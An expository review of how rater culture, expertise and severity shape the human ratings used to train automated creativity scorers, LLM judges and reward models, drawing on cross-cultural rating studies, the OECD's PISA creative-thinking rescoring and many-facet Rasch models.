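# Cultural and rater bias in the data used to score LLM outputs, and how well scoring models transfer between populations

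## How human ratings become automated scores

Automated creativity scoring uses computer programs to estimate how creative people would find an idea, a story or a drawing. Psychologists turned to it because creativity tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge every response. A single study can yield thousands of responses, and people judge less consistently when they are tired. Most current programs use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned language from huge quantities of text, and most base their scores on those that people gave to earlier responses. Companies that build chatbots use similar tools because they must compare the quality of far more answers than people could read.

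PISA, the OECD's international comparison of school students, added a test of creative thinking in 2022. *AI-Powered Scoring for Creative Thinking* (Primi, Beaty and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of scoring such tests by machine. It finds that automated scores come close to human ones on verbal and visual tasks, and lists comparability across cultures among the unsolved problems. If governments compare countries on automated scores, it matters a good deal whose idea of creativity the program has learned.

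### One response, from brick to number

Suppose a test question, called an item, asks for unusual uses for a brick, and someone gives the response "crush it into pigment for paint". Several raters who do not know who wrote the response score it in whole numbers from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). The process is the same if an LLM wrote it. If one rater gives it a 3 and another a 4, the researchers average the two and record a score of 3.5. People who later use that score usually cannot see that the raters disagreed.

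The text and its score of 3.5 then join hundreds or thousands of other such pairs in a training set. The scoring model outputs a number for the text, perhaps 2.6. The training procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it, then moves on to other responses and eventually returns to this one. The trained model can score a response that no rater has read, by predicting the average rating that panel would have given it.

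Much of the data comes from three tasks. The alternate uses task asks people to list creative and uncommon uses for an everyday object, such as a box or a rope, usually within two or three minutes. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) describes it as one of the most widely used tests of divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different answers to an open question.

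The creative problem-solving task describes an awkward everyday situation with no single right answer and asks for a creative solution. In an example from *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024), a coworker's roommate is causing trouble at work, and two people may lose their jobs because of it.

In the five-sentence story task, writers receive three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and must use all of them in a creative five-sentence story. In *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*, Luchini, Moosa and colleagues used this task to collect stories in 11 languages.

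### Why researchers trust the average

Averaging a panel's opinions has a theoretical basis in the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Researchers could not agree on a definition of creativity then, and they still can't. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) review how researchers have used the technique since in *A scattered CAT*. In the original version, people who know the field rate a set of works independently, without training or a definition to follow. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and compares them with one another, so a student's collage is judged against other students' collages rather than a famous artist's work. The researchers then calculate how closely the judges agree.

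Amabile defines a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". By this definition, suitable judges' scores are valid if the judges agree, because there is no separate true level of creativity that they could get wrong.

Much depends on what counts as "appropriate". Agreement within a panel shows that its members share a standard, but not that a panel from another country or profession would share it. A 4 from one panel also doesn't mean the same as a 4 from another, because each panel compared works only within its own set. In a training set that pools several studies, the two 4s count as equal unless someone has put them on a common scale.

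Practice has also moved away from the theory. Beaty and Johnson explain that raters for the alternate uses task are often undergraduates with brief training. Cseh and Jeffries note that training arguably conflicts with the original idea that judges rely on their own opinion. Training may well raise agreement between raters, but some of that agreement then comes from the trainer.

A large enough panel can produce a very stable average rating even when its members hardly agree with each other. Cseh and Jeffries recount a study in which 106 college students rated more than 200 poems and reached an agreement coefficient of .94, above the .83 of ten expert poets. When the researchers adjusted the students' figure to a panel of ten, it fell to .53. By the standard formula for the effect of panel size, that implies an average correlation of only about .10 between two students' ratings. A scoring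 model trained on such a panel's average will reproduce a taste that few of its members individually hold.

### Correlation, ICC and root mean squared error

Three statistics recur in this literature, and a made-up example with four uses for a brick is enough to show how they differ.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Human average | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
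| Prop a door open | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Crush it into pigment for paint | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Heat it and wrap it up as a bed warmer | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how consistently raters score the same responses. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses and not from the raters. For example, Rater A might always be one point harsher than Rater B, a difference in what researchers call severity. One version of the ICC considers only the pattern of scores, so it is 1 for these raters, while another also counts the one-point difference. Suppose the variance between responses is 1.67. The variance between the raters' averages is 0.5, which is halved to 0.25 because the final score averages two people, so the second version gives 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.25), or .87. Both versions are called the ICC, and Cseh and Jeffries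 complain that many researchers do not distinguish between them.

Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the human average and the scoring model's score is 1 here, because the model's score rises by half a point for every point the human average rises.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a model's misses, in points on the scale. The misses here are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.375, and the square root of that is 0.61. So a model with a perfect correlation can still be off by more than half a point, because its scores are squeezed towards the middle. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to rank the four ideas. But a school that admits anyone with a score of 3 or more would let in the doorstop, which the human raters scored below 3. Agreement in level,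 as opposed to ranking, is called calibration. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) likewise conclude that, across the field, a high correlation does not make a program interchangeable with human raters, and that the evidence so far does not support using these scores to assess individuals.

Luchini and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 598 of 997 English stories that four raters had scored. On 172 held-back stories, the model's predictions correlated at .81 with the human average, with an RMSE of .58. On another 144 stories, written to a three-word prompt that was absent from the training data, the correlation was .80 and the RMSE was .61. These are good results, but word count alone correlated with the human average at .55 and .63 on the same two sets. Raters like longer stories, and any model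 trained on their scores can learn that preference.

### Four kinds of automated score, and where people come in

**Semantic distance** is the oldest method still in use, and it needs no ratings. A program processes a large body of text and gives each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects the contexts in which the word appears. "Hammer" and "nail" appear in similar contexts and get similar vectors, while "hammer" and "tissue" do not. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A use is supposed to be more original the farther it is from the object. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*: the angle between "shovel" and the response "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" is 68 degrees, so the cosine is .37 and the distance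 is .63.

Human influence also enters the scores through the texts used to build them. Beaty and Johnson built their scores from English-language sources, including web pages, film and television subtitles, Wikipedia, news reports, school textbooks and literary works. Huang and colleagues argue that distances from such texts measure novelty against the habits of mostly Western-educated authors, and may score cultural difference as lower creativity. That concern seems fair, but the error could also raise scores, because a use for an object that is common in one country but rare in English text would be rated as highly original.

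Researchers also use human ratings to decide which version of the method to trust. A response of several words, for example, needs a rule for combining the words' vectors. Beaty and Johnson found that the scores of 171 participants correlated with human ratings at −.37 when they added the vectors and at .91 when they multiplied them. Both figures come from a statistical model that removes measurement noise and compares people rather than single responses. The correlation is much weaker for single responses, and Luchini and colleagues cite a value of .20 from a large 2023 study.

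**A fine-tuned scorer**, like the one in the brick example, is an existing language model with extra training on responses and their human scores. The best known is Ocsai, which its developers first built in 2023 by training GPT-3 on 27,217 alternate uses responses from nine datasets. Its scores had a correlation of .81 with human ratings, compared with .20 for semantic distance in the same study. Open Creativity Scoring, the website that offers both methods, now lists semantic distance as a legacy option.

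These scorers are trained to predict human ratings, so they learn to reward whatever the raters rewarded. Their accuracy depends on what they are scoring. Luchini and colleagues report that an earlier RoBERTa scorer for the creative problem-solving task predicted originality ratings with a correlation of about .80. Laverghetta and colleagues, who used the scorer to guide an LLM in writing new test items, report a correlation of .41 on problems that were missing from its training data. They name its raters' Western background as a limitation.

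**A prompted LLM judge** is a general-purpose LLM that is instructed to rate a response but has had no special training in rating. People influence its scores through the wording of the instruction, any example ratings it includes, and everything the developer used to build the LLM, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect. *How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4's scores for alternate uses correlated with human scores at .53 without examples and .66 with a few.

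In an experiment in spring 2026, six newer LLMs rated 992 AI-generated images without being shown any examples. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at between .57 and .68, but they scored the images higher, with averages from 2.67 to 3.63 against a human average of 2.39. On hand-drawn sketches, the LLMs scored lower than humans, with averages from 1.79 to 2.19 against 2.95, so no single correction would fix both biases.

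A **reward model** scores an LLM's answers so that a developer can train the LLM to produce better ones. It usually learns from choices instead of ratings. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks one, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the scores can't be checked against a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. The annotators' preferences also have a wider effect than a rater's, because they shape what the LLM writes.

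### Whose judgement, and for whom?

Anyone using these scores needs to know whose judgement they reproduce and whether they still hold for people and texts outside the training data. The second question is the problem of transfer. "Outside the training data" can mean several things, and studies often don't distinguish between them.

A scorer built on adults' stories might be used on stories by children, or by people who write in another language. The standard is unchanged, so the right score is still, in principle, the one the original raters would have given. The danger is that the program will score unfamiliar material incorrectly.

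A panel in another country may give the same stories different average ratings. A scorer that perfectly reproduces the original panel's ratings could then be wrong by the standards of the people who now want to use it. Making the scorer better at reading the stories would not help, because the ratings it needs to match are different.

Tests across languages tend to change both the language of the responses and the people rating them. Luchini and colleagues, for example, recruited separate raters for each language, which is the sensible way to get fluent readers. But if a scorer does worse in one language than in another, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the scorer handles stories in that language less well or the raters applied a different standard. Separating these explanations requires two panels to rate the same responses.

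Automated scorers may also disagree with human raters when an LLM wrote some of the responses. Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, in Italian, from 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. Two trained human raters gave the more creative half of the students an average of 2.11, ChatGPT-4o 1.99 and the other half of the students 1.96. Three automated scorers (Ocsai, the multilingual CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself) all ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas first. The human ranking is uncertain because the gaps are small and the researchers used the raters' own scores to pick out the more creative half. Still, Ocsai's correlation with the human raters fell from .59 on the students' ideas alone to .28 when ChatGPT-4o's were included. ChatGPT-4o's lead in the automated scores disappeared when the researchers controlled for elaboration, the amount of detail in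 a response, so those scores may have depended more on detail than on authorship.

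## Choosing raters: how culture and expertise affect judgements of creativity

Teams that need ratings for a training set often ask whoever is nearby, usually psychology students, but the choice of raters can affect the results. Panels from different countries mostly rank the same drawings in much the same order, though one panel may score them all higher than the other. Panels with different expertise can disagree about the order itself. In a comparison of short stories by people and by LLMs, experts thought the people's stories were more creative, and non-experts thought the LLMs' were.

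### What the East–West claim rests on

Most researchers define a creative idea as one that is both original and appropriate. A popular claim is that East Asian judges give more weight to appropriateness and Western judges more to originality. Morris and Leung (2010), in *Creativity East and West*, attribute this to social norms that favour novelty in the West and usefulness in the East. On their account, the difference should appear only in situations that evoke those norms. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Culture Shape Creativity?*, repeat the contrast in a short review and add that Westerners may value the two about equally.

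If the claim is right, a scoring model trained on American ratings would give lower scores to practical ideas that a Korean teacher would consider creative. But much of the evidence concerns the ideas people produce, not how they rate other people's ideas. *Fostering Creativity and Critical Thinking in College* cites studies in which Israelis produced more original ideas than Singaporeans, who produced more appropriate ones. Dutch students and Koreans differed in a similar way. In another study, Taiwanese participants both produced and selected more useful ideas than Americans, and selecting ideas is at least close to judging them. Still, someone whose schooling rewarded useful answers may produce many of them but still give the top creativity score to a wild idea.

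There is more theory than data on this subject. Hempel and Sue-Chan (2010), in *Culture and the Assessment of Creativity*, noted that researchers knew little about which features of an idea experts consider when they assess it. McCarthy, Chen and McNamee (2018), in *Novelty and Usefulness Trade-Off*, offer a model without new data. They propose, as a testable prediction, that East Asians, who on this theory think more holistically, see a stronger trade-off between novelty and usefulness than Westerners do, so that the more novel an idea is, the less useful it seems to them.

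Researchers can test for cultural differences directly by having judges from two countries rate the same work. Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (2021) review several such experiments in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*. In the best known, published by Weihua Niu and Robert Sternberg in 2001, American and Chinese students made collages and drew alien creatures. Judges from both countries rated the Americans' work as more creative, and the two panels differed only slightly in the criteria they used. German and Chinese judges likewise agreed that German participants had done better, once on a workplace problem and once on artwork. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture rewards its own kind of creativity. However, they are mostly about group averages, and two panels can agree on which group did better while disagreeing about many individual pieces.

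### Drawings that two countries rated alike

In *Creativity in Drawings of Geometric Shapes* (2002), Chen, Kasof and colleagues studied individual drawings by 50 European American and 48 Chinese students. Each student drew three pictures, titled "Triangle", "Rectangle" and "Circle", and half of the students were told to be creative. Eight Chinese and six European American undergraduates with little or no art training then rated all 294 drawings from 1 to 5 without knowing who had made them. A few drawings contained English words or Chinese characters, which might have revealed the artist's cultural group, although a Chinese student had written one of the English words.

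The two panels' creativity ratings correlated at .93 to .95 for each shape and .97 for the three shapes together. The panels agreed almost as well on technical quality and on how much they liked the drawings (.93 for both). Neither panel favoured its own country's artists. A plain triangle scored worst. The drawings that scored best gave the title another meaning, such as a circle of friends, or showed part of the shape from an odd angle.

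The Chinese judges gave scores about a quarter of a point higher on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that people from a culture that encourages modesty may rate others' work more highly, but they did not test this.

With a correlation of .97, the panels are very unlikely to have judged the work by different standards, at least on this task. But agreement was easy here. Students who weren't told to be creative averaged between 1.5 and 1.8 out of 5, so the set contained many plain shapes, and almost anyone can tell a plain circle from a more inventive drawing, such as a circle of friends. Correlations run higher when the work varies this much in quality. The judges also rated only uniqueness, not appropriateness, so half of the East–West claim went untested.

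Chen and colleagues chose triangles and circles partly because they mean much the same in both countries, and they warn that other prompts might not. They cite a study in which children wrote about an animal's adventures. The Chinese children were more likely than the Canadians to choose dragons and pandas, and less likely to choose unicorns and cougars. A judge can often guess where such a story comes from. Chen and colleagues say experiments have shown that changing only the apparent group of a work's creator is enough to produce favouritism.

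Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy used a task that allowed more variety. They took 100 drawings of alien creatures, half by students at a university in Russia and half by students at a university in the United Arab Emirates. Fifty-three other students from each university rated all the drawings from 1 to 5. The two groups' average ratings for each drawing correlated at .89, so they again broadly agreed on which drawings were better.

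| Drawings by | Average from Russian raters | Average from Emirati raters |
|---|---|---|
| Russian students | 3.12 | 2.54 |
| Emirati students | 2.33 | 1.94 |

Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy stress that the Russians rated their compatriots' drawings far higher than the Emiratis rated theirs, at 3.12 against 1.94. That gap combines any favouritism with the Emirati raters' harsher scoring, by about half a point on everything, and both panels' preference for the Russian drawings. The Russian raters preferred those drawings by 0.79 points and the Emirati raters by 0.60. Favouritism could explain this difference of about a fifth of a point, but so could the Emirati raters using a narrower range of the scale.

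So scoring models trained on the two panels would rank these drawings in much the same order, but one would give lower scores than the other. (Telling a strict panel from one that truly disagrees takes a rating design made for the purpose.)

### Sixteen stories and four kinds of assessor

Stories carry more cultural content than triangles do. For *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor on Assessing Creativity*, op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected stories from university students in China and the Netherlands, from ChatGPT 3.5, and from Kimi, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Moonshot. All of them had to write a story of 500 to 600 words, or characters in Chinese, that used three given sentences in its beginning, middle and end. Half were told to write something very creative and half to write something ordinary.

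The researchers drew 16 stories at random, two creative and two ordinary from each of the four sources. ChatGPT translated each story into the other language, two of the researchers checked the translations, and they replaced revealing names of people and cities with neutral ones. Thirty new assessors of each type then rated every story from 1 to 6 for creativity, originality and appropriateness. For Kimi and ChatGPT, each "assessor" was a separate chat session, run in June 2024 with versions that are now long out of date.

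The students' average ratings were as follows.

| Stories by | Originality (Chinese assessors) | Originality (Dutch assessors) | Appropriateness (Chinese assessors) | Appropriateness (Dutch assessors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese students | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.53 |
| Kimi | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.73 | 3.93 |
| Dutch students | 3.49 | 2.77 | 3.72 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 3.78 | 4.03 |

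op ‘t Hof and colleagues conclude that assessors from both cultures found the Chinese stories more original, counting Kimi's as Chinese. They had expected the opposite from the Chinese assessors. They also conclude that assessors of either culture found stories from their own culture more appropriate.

The averages make both conclusions look narrower. Most of the lead in originality comes from the four stories by Chinese students. The Chinese assessors gave Kimi and ChatGPT practically the same score. On appropriateness, the Dutch assessors preferred Western stories by about 0.4 points, while the Chinese assessors preferred Chinese stories by a negligible 0.01 points. The researchers' regression showed no significant difference between Chinese and Western assessors in this respect. But it pools the students with the chatbots, and it probably gives the chatbots more weight because it accounts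 for their much steadier ratings.

The same data also include ratings of overall creativity, which bear more directly on the East–West claim. If Chinese students gave extra weight to appropriateness, their creativity ratings should follow it. Across the 16 stories, those ratings correlated with originality at .97 and with appropriateness at only .20. The Dutch students' creativity ratings followed originality just as closely (.98) and fell as appropriateness rose (−.86). McCarthy and colleagues expected the trade-off between originality and appropriateness to be stronger in the East, but it appeared among the Dutch assessors instead, whose ratings of the two correlated at −.92, compared with .18 for the Chinese assessors.

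I would not build a theory on that either, is what a cautious reader might say, and the agreement figures bear them out.

The Chinese students hardly agreed with one another about appropriateness. The intraclass correlation for a single assessor was .02, compared with .11 for the Dutch students, and it was only .33 for the average of all 30 Chinese students' ratings. An average that noisy cannot correlate strongly with anything. "Appropriate" may be a vague criterion for judging a story.

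The two student panels' ratings correlated at .74 on creativity, .65 on originality and .03 on appropriateness. The creativity correlation is lower than for the drawings, which would fit the idea that culture matters more in stories. But with only 16 stories, the true correlation for creativity could plausibly be between about .4 and .9.

Students of both nationalities rated the human stories as more original than the AI ones, while the chatbots' originality ratings showed no clear difference between the two. The chatbots, however, rated the AI stories as more appropriate than the human ones. They also used a narrow part of the scale, never gave a 1, and barely distinguished originality from appropriateness. The two ratings correlated at .87 for Kimi and .89 for ChatGPT.

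The regression uses 1,920 ratings of 16 stories, and it treats the assessors as a sample but the stories as fixed. It can therefore suggest that other students would react to these stories in the same way, but it can't show that other Chinese stories would seem more original, because one unusually inventive Chinese student could account for a good part of the effect.

Translation is a bigger problem for the finding on appropriateness. Every assessor read the stories from their own culture in the original language and the others in translation. A preference for stories from one's own culture may therefore be a preference for untranslated prose. The Dutch students also read everything in English, which was a second language for almost all of them. The researchers dropped 11 of the 41 Dutch students they recruited because those 11 apparently did not take the task seriously.

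The length limit also complicates the comparison, because 500 Chinese characters and 500 English words do not hold the same amount of story. Op 't Hof and colleagues think the limit let the Chinese writers say more, which could explain why they scored higher on originality.

Counting each chat session as a separate subject also overstates the evidence, because the 30 sessions with Kimi are one model answering 30 times. The intraclass correlation for creativity was .82 for a single session, compared with .14 for a single Chinese student. The study has 60 human assessors but only two artificial ones, so more sessions would not show how Chinese and American chatbots differ in general.

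### Sixteen country-language groups, each rating its own

The OECD has much more data. Coders originally gave each answer in its 2022 PISA creative thinking test full, partial or no credit, under rules that coders in any country could apply in the same way. The OECD explains that, as a result, the scores did not show which answers were the most creative. Research teams therefore rescored a sample between September 2024 and April 2025. According to the OECD's *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking*, drafted by Foster and Ettejjari, more than 100 judges scored nearly 38,000 responses from 14,830 students in 16 country-language groups across 14 countries.

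According to the methods annex to the OECD's *Creative minds in action*, the judges were creativity researchers who had grown up in their country or had lived there for a long time. They scored responses to seven tasks, including designing a science fair poster and suggesting ways to save bees. They first gave each response a single holistic score from 1 to 7, aiming, as instructed, for a bell-shaped spread of scores within their own country. Then they scored each idea separately for appropriateness (0 to 2), originality (0 to 3) and value, or how useful the idea is for its purpose (0 to 3). On tasks that asked for several ideas, they also scored how much the ideas differed. A third method, which sorted ideas into a tree of possible solutions, covered only two tasks.

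The OECD reports that appropriateness, originality and value together explained about 66% of the variation in holistic scores. On average, originality accounted for the largest share that the other criteria could not explain, but in Greece, Colombia, Chile and Korea, appropriateness did. Korea fits the East–West claim, but it is unclear how Greece, Colombia and Chile would. If these differences are real, a recruiter could not predict them by sorting countries into East and West.

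These may not be real differences between judges, however. Each team scored only its own country's responses, so a Korean judge and a Chilean judge never rated the same answer. If Chilean students ignored the instructions more often, appropriateness would vary more in Chile and explain more of the holistic scores there, even if judges everywhere used the same standard. The tasks might also work differently from country to country, as Bokhove finds in *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment*. The OECD says only that "students and/or judges may differ" in how they interpret creative quality, and warns against comparing the groups directly.

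The holistic scores also can't show whether one country's judges are stricter than another's, because the bell-shaped spread gives an average answer a middling score in every country by design.

The small number of judges per response is also a weakness. Two judges scored at least 100 responses to each task and discussed their scores until they correlated above .75. One of them then scored the whole sample, typically 300 to 400 responses. For a given task, an apparently Greek or Korean view of creativity may therefore be largely the view of one Greek or Korean researcher. The same people also gave the holistic score before the separate scores, so the holistic score may have influenced the others.

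The OECD could answer much of this with a fairly small addition. If every team also scored one common set of translated responses, the judges could be compared directly, though translation would bring back the difficulty that op ‘t Hof and colleagues ran into.

### Experts and non-experts on stories by LLMs

The panels that disagree most sharply are made up of raters who live in similar places and read the same language. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas gave the three-word story task to 60 people in the UK and 60 LLMs from 2024 or earlier. They had 431 stories after removing those that were too short or too long.

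Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as experts and rated all the stories. A separate group of 96 UK residents, recruited online, rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all the stories.

| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of LLM stories | Correct guesses of human or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
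| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three LLMs | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

These gaps are large for a five-point scale and go in opposite directions. A scoring model would learn to mark down the typical LLM story of 2024 if trained on the experts' ratings, but to reward it if trained on the non-experts' ratings.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then checked which measurable features of a story were associated with high ratings. The experts favoured stories whose content differed from the other stories on the same three words. The non-experts favoured stories with many different words and gave lower scores to those with unusual content. The LLM judges had the same preferences as the non-experts, but more strongly. The LLMs' stories were longer and wordier than the people's, but they shared a few themes and stock phrases, such as "In the heart of the", which appeared 33 times.

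The experts' apparent ability to see through fancy vocabulary may come partly from having read more of the stories. Each expert read all 431, while the non-experts read about 14 each on average. A reader who meets "in the heart of the" only once has no reason to mind it, but by the thirtieth time it is clearly unoriginal. A team could test this explanation by giving some non-experts the whole set.

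Suspicion of AI may also have played a part. Nobody told the experts who had written each story, but they had to guess and were nearly always right. op ‘t Hof and colleagues cite research in which people generally rated a work as less creative when they believed an AI had made it. This suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because the non-experts also guessed right four times out of five and still preferred the LLMs' stories.

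Two graduate students are weak evidence for claims about experts in general. They agreed well with each other, but so might any two people with the same training. Expert ratings of pictures call for similar caution. In an experiment in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, the expert raters agreed moderately with one another about creativity (intraclass correlation .49). Their ratings had no reliable correlation with those of two other groups of raters and only a weak one (.28) with those of a third. The experts did not agree with one another about beauty.

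Amabile's definition of creativity provides no way to choose between two panels when the raters within each panel agree, so someone has to decide whose opinion the score should represent. A publisher looking for new writers might want the experts. A company that sells bedtime stories to the general public could reasonably prefer the non-experts, provided it knows that they may give higher scores to stories with long words.

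### What to decide and record when recruiting

Researchers report raters' nationality more often than any other characteristic, but it is rather imprecise. Chen and colleagues drew their American artists from a larger sample with more Asian Americans (96) than European Americans (74), so "American" would have meant something else if they had not selected one group. The "Western" assessors in the story experiment included one Eurasian student and two with both European and Asian backgrounds. It is better to record separately where raters grew up, where they live now and how long they have lived there. The OECD's rule that judges must be natives or long-term residents is sensible, but future users of the data will want to know which each judge was.

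The data should record at least the rater's first language and the language in which they read the responses. It should also show whether each response is a translation, and who or what translated it. Without that information, nobody can tell a cultural preference from a dislike of translated prose.

Researchers should define expertise by specific criteria, such as years of paid writing or a degree in design. In the studies above, "expert" covers both psychology students who write and academics who study creativity, and there is no reason to think that these groups share a standard. Researchers should also record how many responses each rater has read, and in what order, because exposure and expertise are easily confused.

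These studies provide the least evidence about age. Chen and colleagues, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy, and op 't Hof and colleagues all used students as raters. Ismayilzada and colleagues' non-experts had an average age of about 40 and their experts were graduate students, so the two groups may have differed in age as well as expertise. In the PISA project, adult researchers judged the ideas of 15-year-olds. It is not known whether other 15-year-olds would have chosen the same winners, and a scoring model for schools trained on the adults' judgements would reproduce the adults' preferences.

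The number of raters to hire depends on who they are and what they are rating. We can use the single-assessor figures from the story experiment to estimate roughly how many students are needed for an average rating with a reliability of .80, a common target. The standard formula gives about 9 Dutch or 23 Chinese students for originality, and about 32 Dutch or 200 Chinese students for appropriateness. If a team would need as many as 200 raters, it would do better to rewrite the question than to keep hiring.

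Finally, the team should keep every individual rating, with a code for the rater who gave it, as well as the average. The same advice applies to people who choose between chatbot answers for a reward model, since they also differ in background.

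## Collecting ratings so that strict raters can be told from cultural differences

In the OECD's rescoring project and in Luchini and colleagues' collection of stories in 11 languages, each panel scored only work from its own country or language. Researchers can't determine statistically whether a panel's low scores come from strict raters or weaker work unless the panels have scored some of the same responses, so they need to arrange that overlap before rating starts.

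### How raters' habits distort scores

A severe rater gives the same work lower scores than other raters do, and a correlation does not show this difference. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Their scores all correlated about equally well with the human scores (.47 to .56), but the strictest and most lenient LLMs differed by 219 points on average. Trained people can agree far more closely. On a set of English school essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while eleven LLMs spanned 15% to 33% of it, though eleven raters will naturally spread out more than two.

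Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call this centrality and give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Such a rater's scores make ordinary and brilliant responses look more alike than they are. If politeness or school custom makes a country's whole panel reluctant to give a 1 or a 7, the responses it rates will appear unusually uniform.

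Halo occurs when a rater's general impression affects scores that are supposed to be separate. For example, a rater who loves a story may raise its score for appropriateness as well as originality. Some correlation between scores is genuine because good writers are good at several things, so Sunkavalli counts as halo only what remains after a statistical model has accounted for the quality of the essay. Asking an LLM for each score in a separate request halved the halo. Human raters can similarly score the whole set on one criterion before starting the next, if the budget allows. It is still unclear whether LLMs show more halo than trained people, because Sunkavalli's two comparisons disagreed.

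A rater's standard can also drift during the work. Fatigue is one cause, and it may also make the rater worse at telling good responses from weak ones. A decent response can also look poor straight after a brilliant one. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, estimate how much the level of the last person rated carries over into each rater's next score, and how sharply raters discriminate as the session goes on. A simple precaution is to shuffle the responses. If a panel rates all the Dutch responses in the morning and all the Chinese ones in the afternoon, drift will look like a difference between countries.

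Replacing an LLM rater with a newer model can change how severe its ratings are, even though LLMs don't tire as human raters do. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how strict each rater is at the same time as how good the work is. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for test questions, and its facets are the people, the tasks and the raters. In words, the equation that Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019) use in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity* is:

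log-odds of score k over score k−1 = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a response, for example, a 4 rather than a 3. Ability is the creativity of the person who wrote the response, though a researcher who wants to score single responses can use the quality of the response instead. Item difficulty is higher for tasks on which everyone tends to score badly. Rater severity lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor for everyone the rater judges. The threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next, since raters may be much more reluctant to give a 5 than a 3.

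Suppose a person has an ability of 1.0, a task has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.5, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1. That is a 62% chance of a 4 if the rater is choosing between those two scores. For a rater with a severity of 0.9, the right side is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

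A difference of 0.9 is realistic. In one of the two datasets that Primi and colleagues reanalysed, the strictest of four raters differed from the most lenient by that much. In the other, the strictest and most lenient of three raters of metaphors differed by 1.82, enough to change the odds sixfold, while the two metaphor tasks differed in difficulty by only 0.40. The researchers then convert each estimated ability back to the original scale, as the score that an average rater would have given on an average task.

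Correcting for rater strictness is unnecessary when every rater scores everyone, because a strict rater lowers all the scores alike. In Primi and colleagues' complete data, in which four raters scored 298 people, corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at .99. They then kept only two of the four raters for each person, in varying pairs. Uncorrected averages from this reduced data correlated with the complete-data scores at .79, compared with .95 for corrected scores, because some people were scored by a strict pair and others by a lenient one.

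The model also changed the ranking of AI systems when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries, most of them written by AI. They had to fit a separate model for each system because a joint one did not work, so part of the change may come from differences between the models' scales.

If two national panels rate no responses in common, the model cannot separate differences in severity between the panels from differences in ability between the people they rated. Adding 0.5 to the severity of every rater in one country and 0.5 to the ability of everyone whose work they rated leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the equation. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one set of estimates to the other.

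Researchers who suspect that some raters are harsher on one group can subtract another term, the rater-by-group interaction. It is zero for a rater who is equally strict with everyone, positive for a group that the rater treats more harshly than usual, and negative for a group that the rater favours. Estimating it requires raters who have scored work from both groups. The term measures only how raters differ from one another, so if every rater on both panels undervalues one country's work to the same degree, the model will estimate lower ability there.

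Primi and colleagues (2019) did not test this interaction but listed it as future work. A later review of PISA scoring, also by Primi and colleagues, again proposes many-facet Rasch models for comparing cultures. Mignemi and colleagues go further and allow each rater to be unexpectedly harsh or lenient toward each individual.

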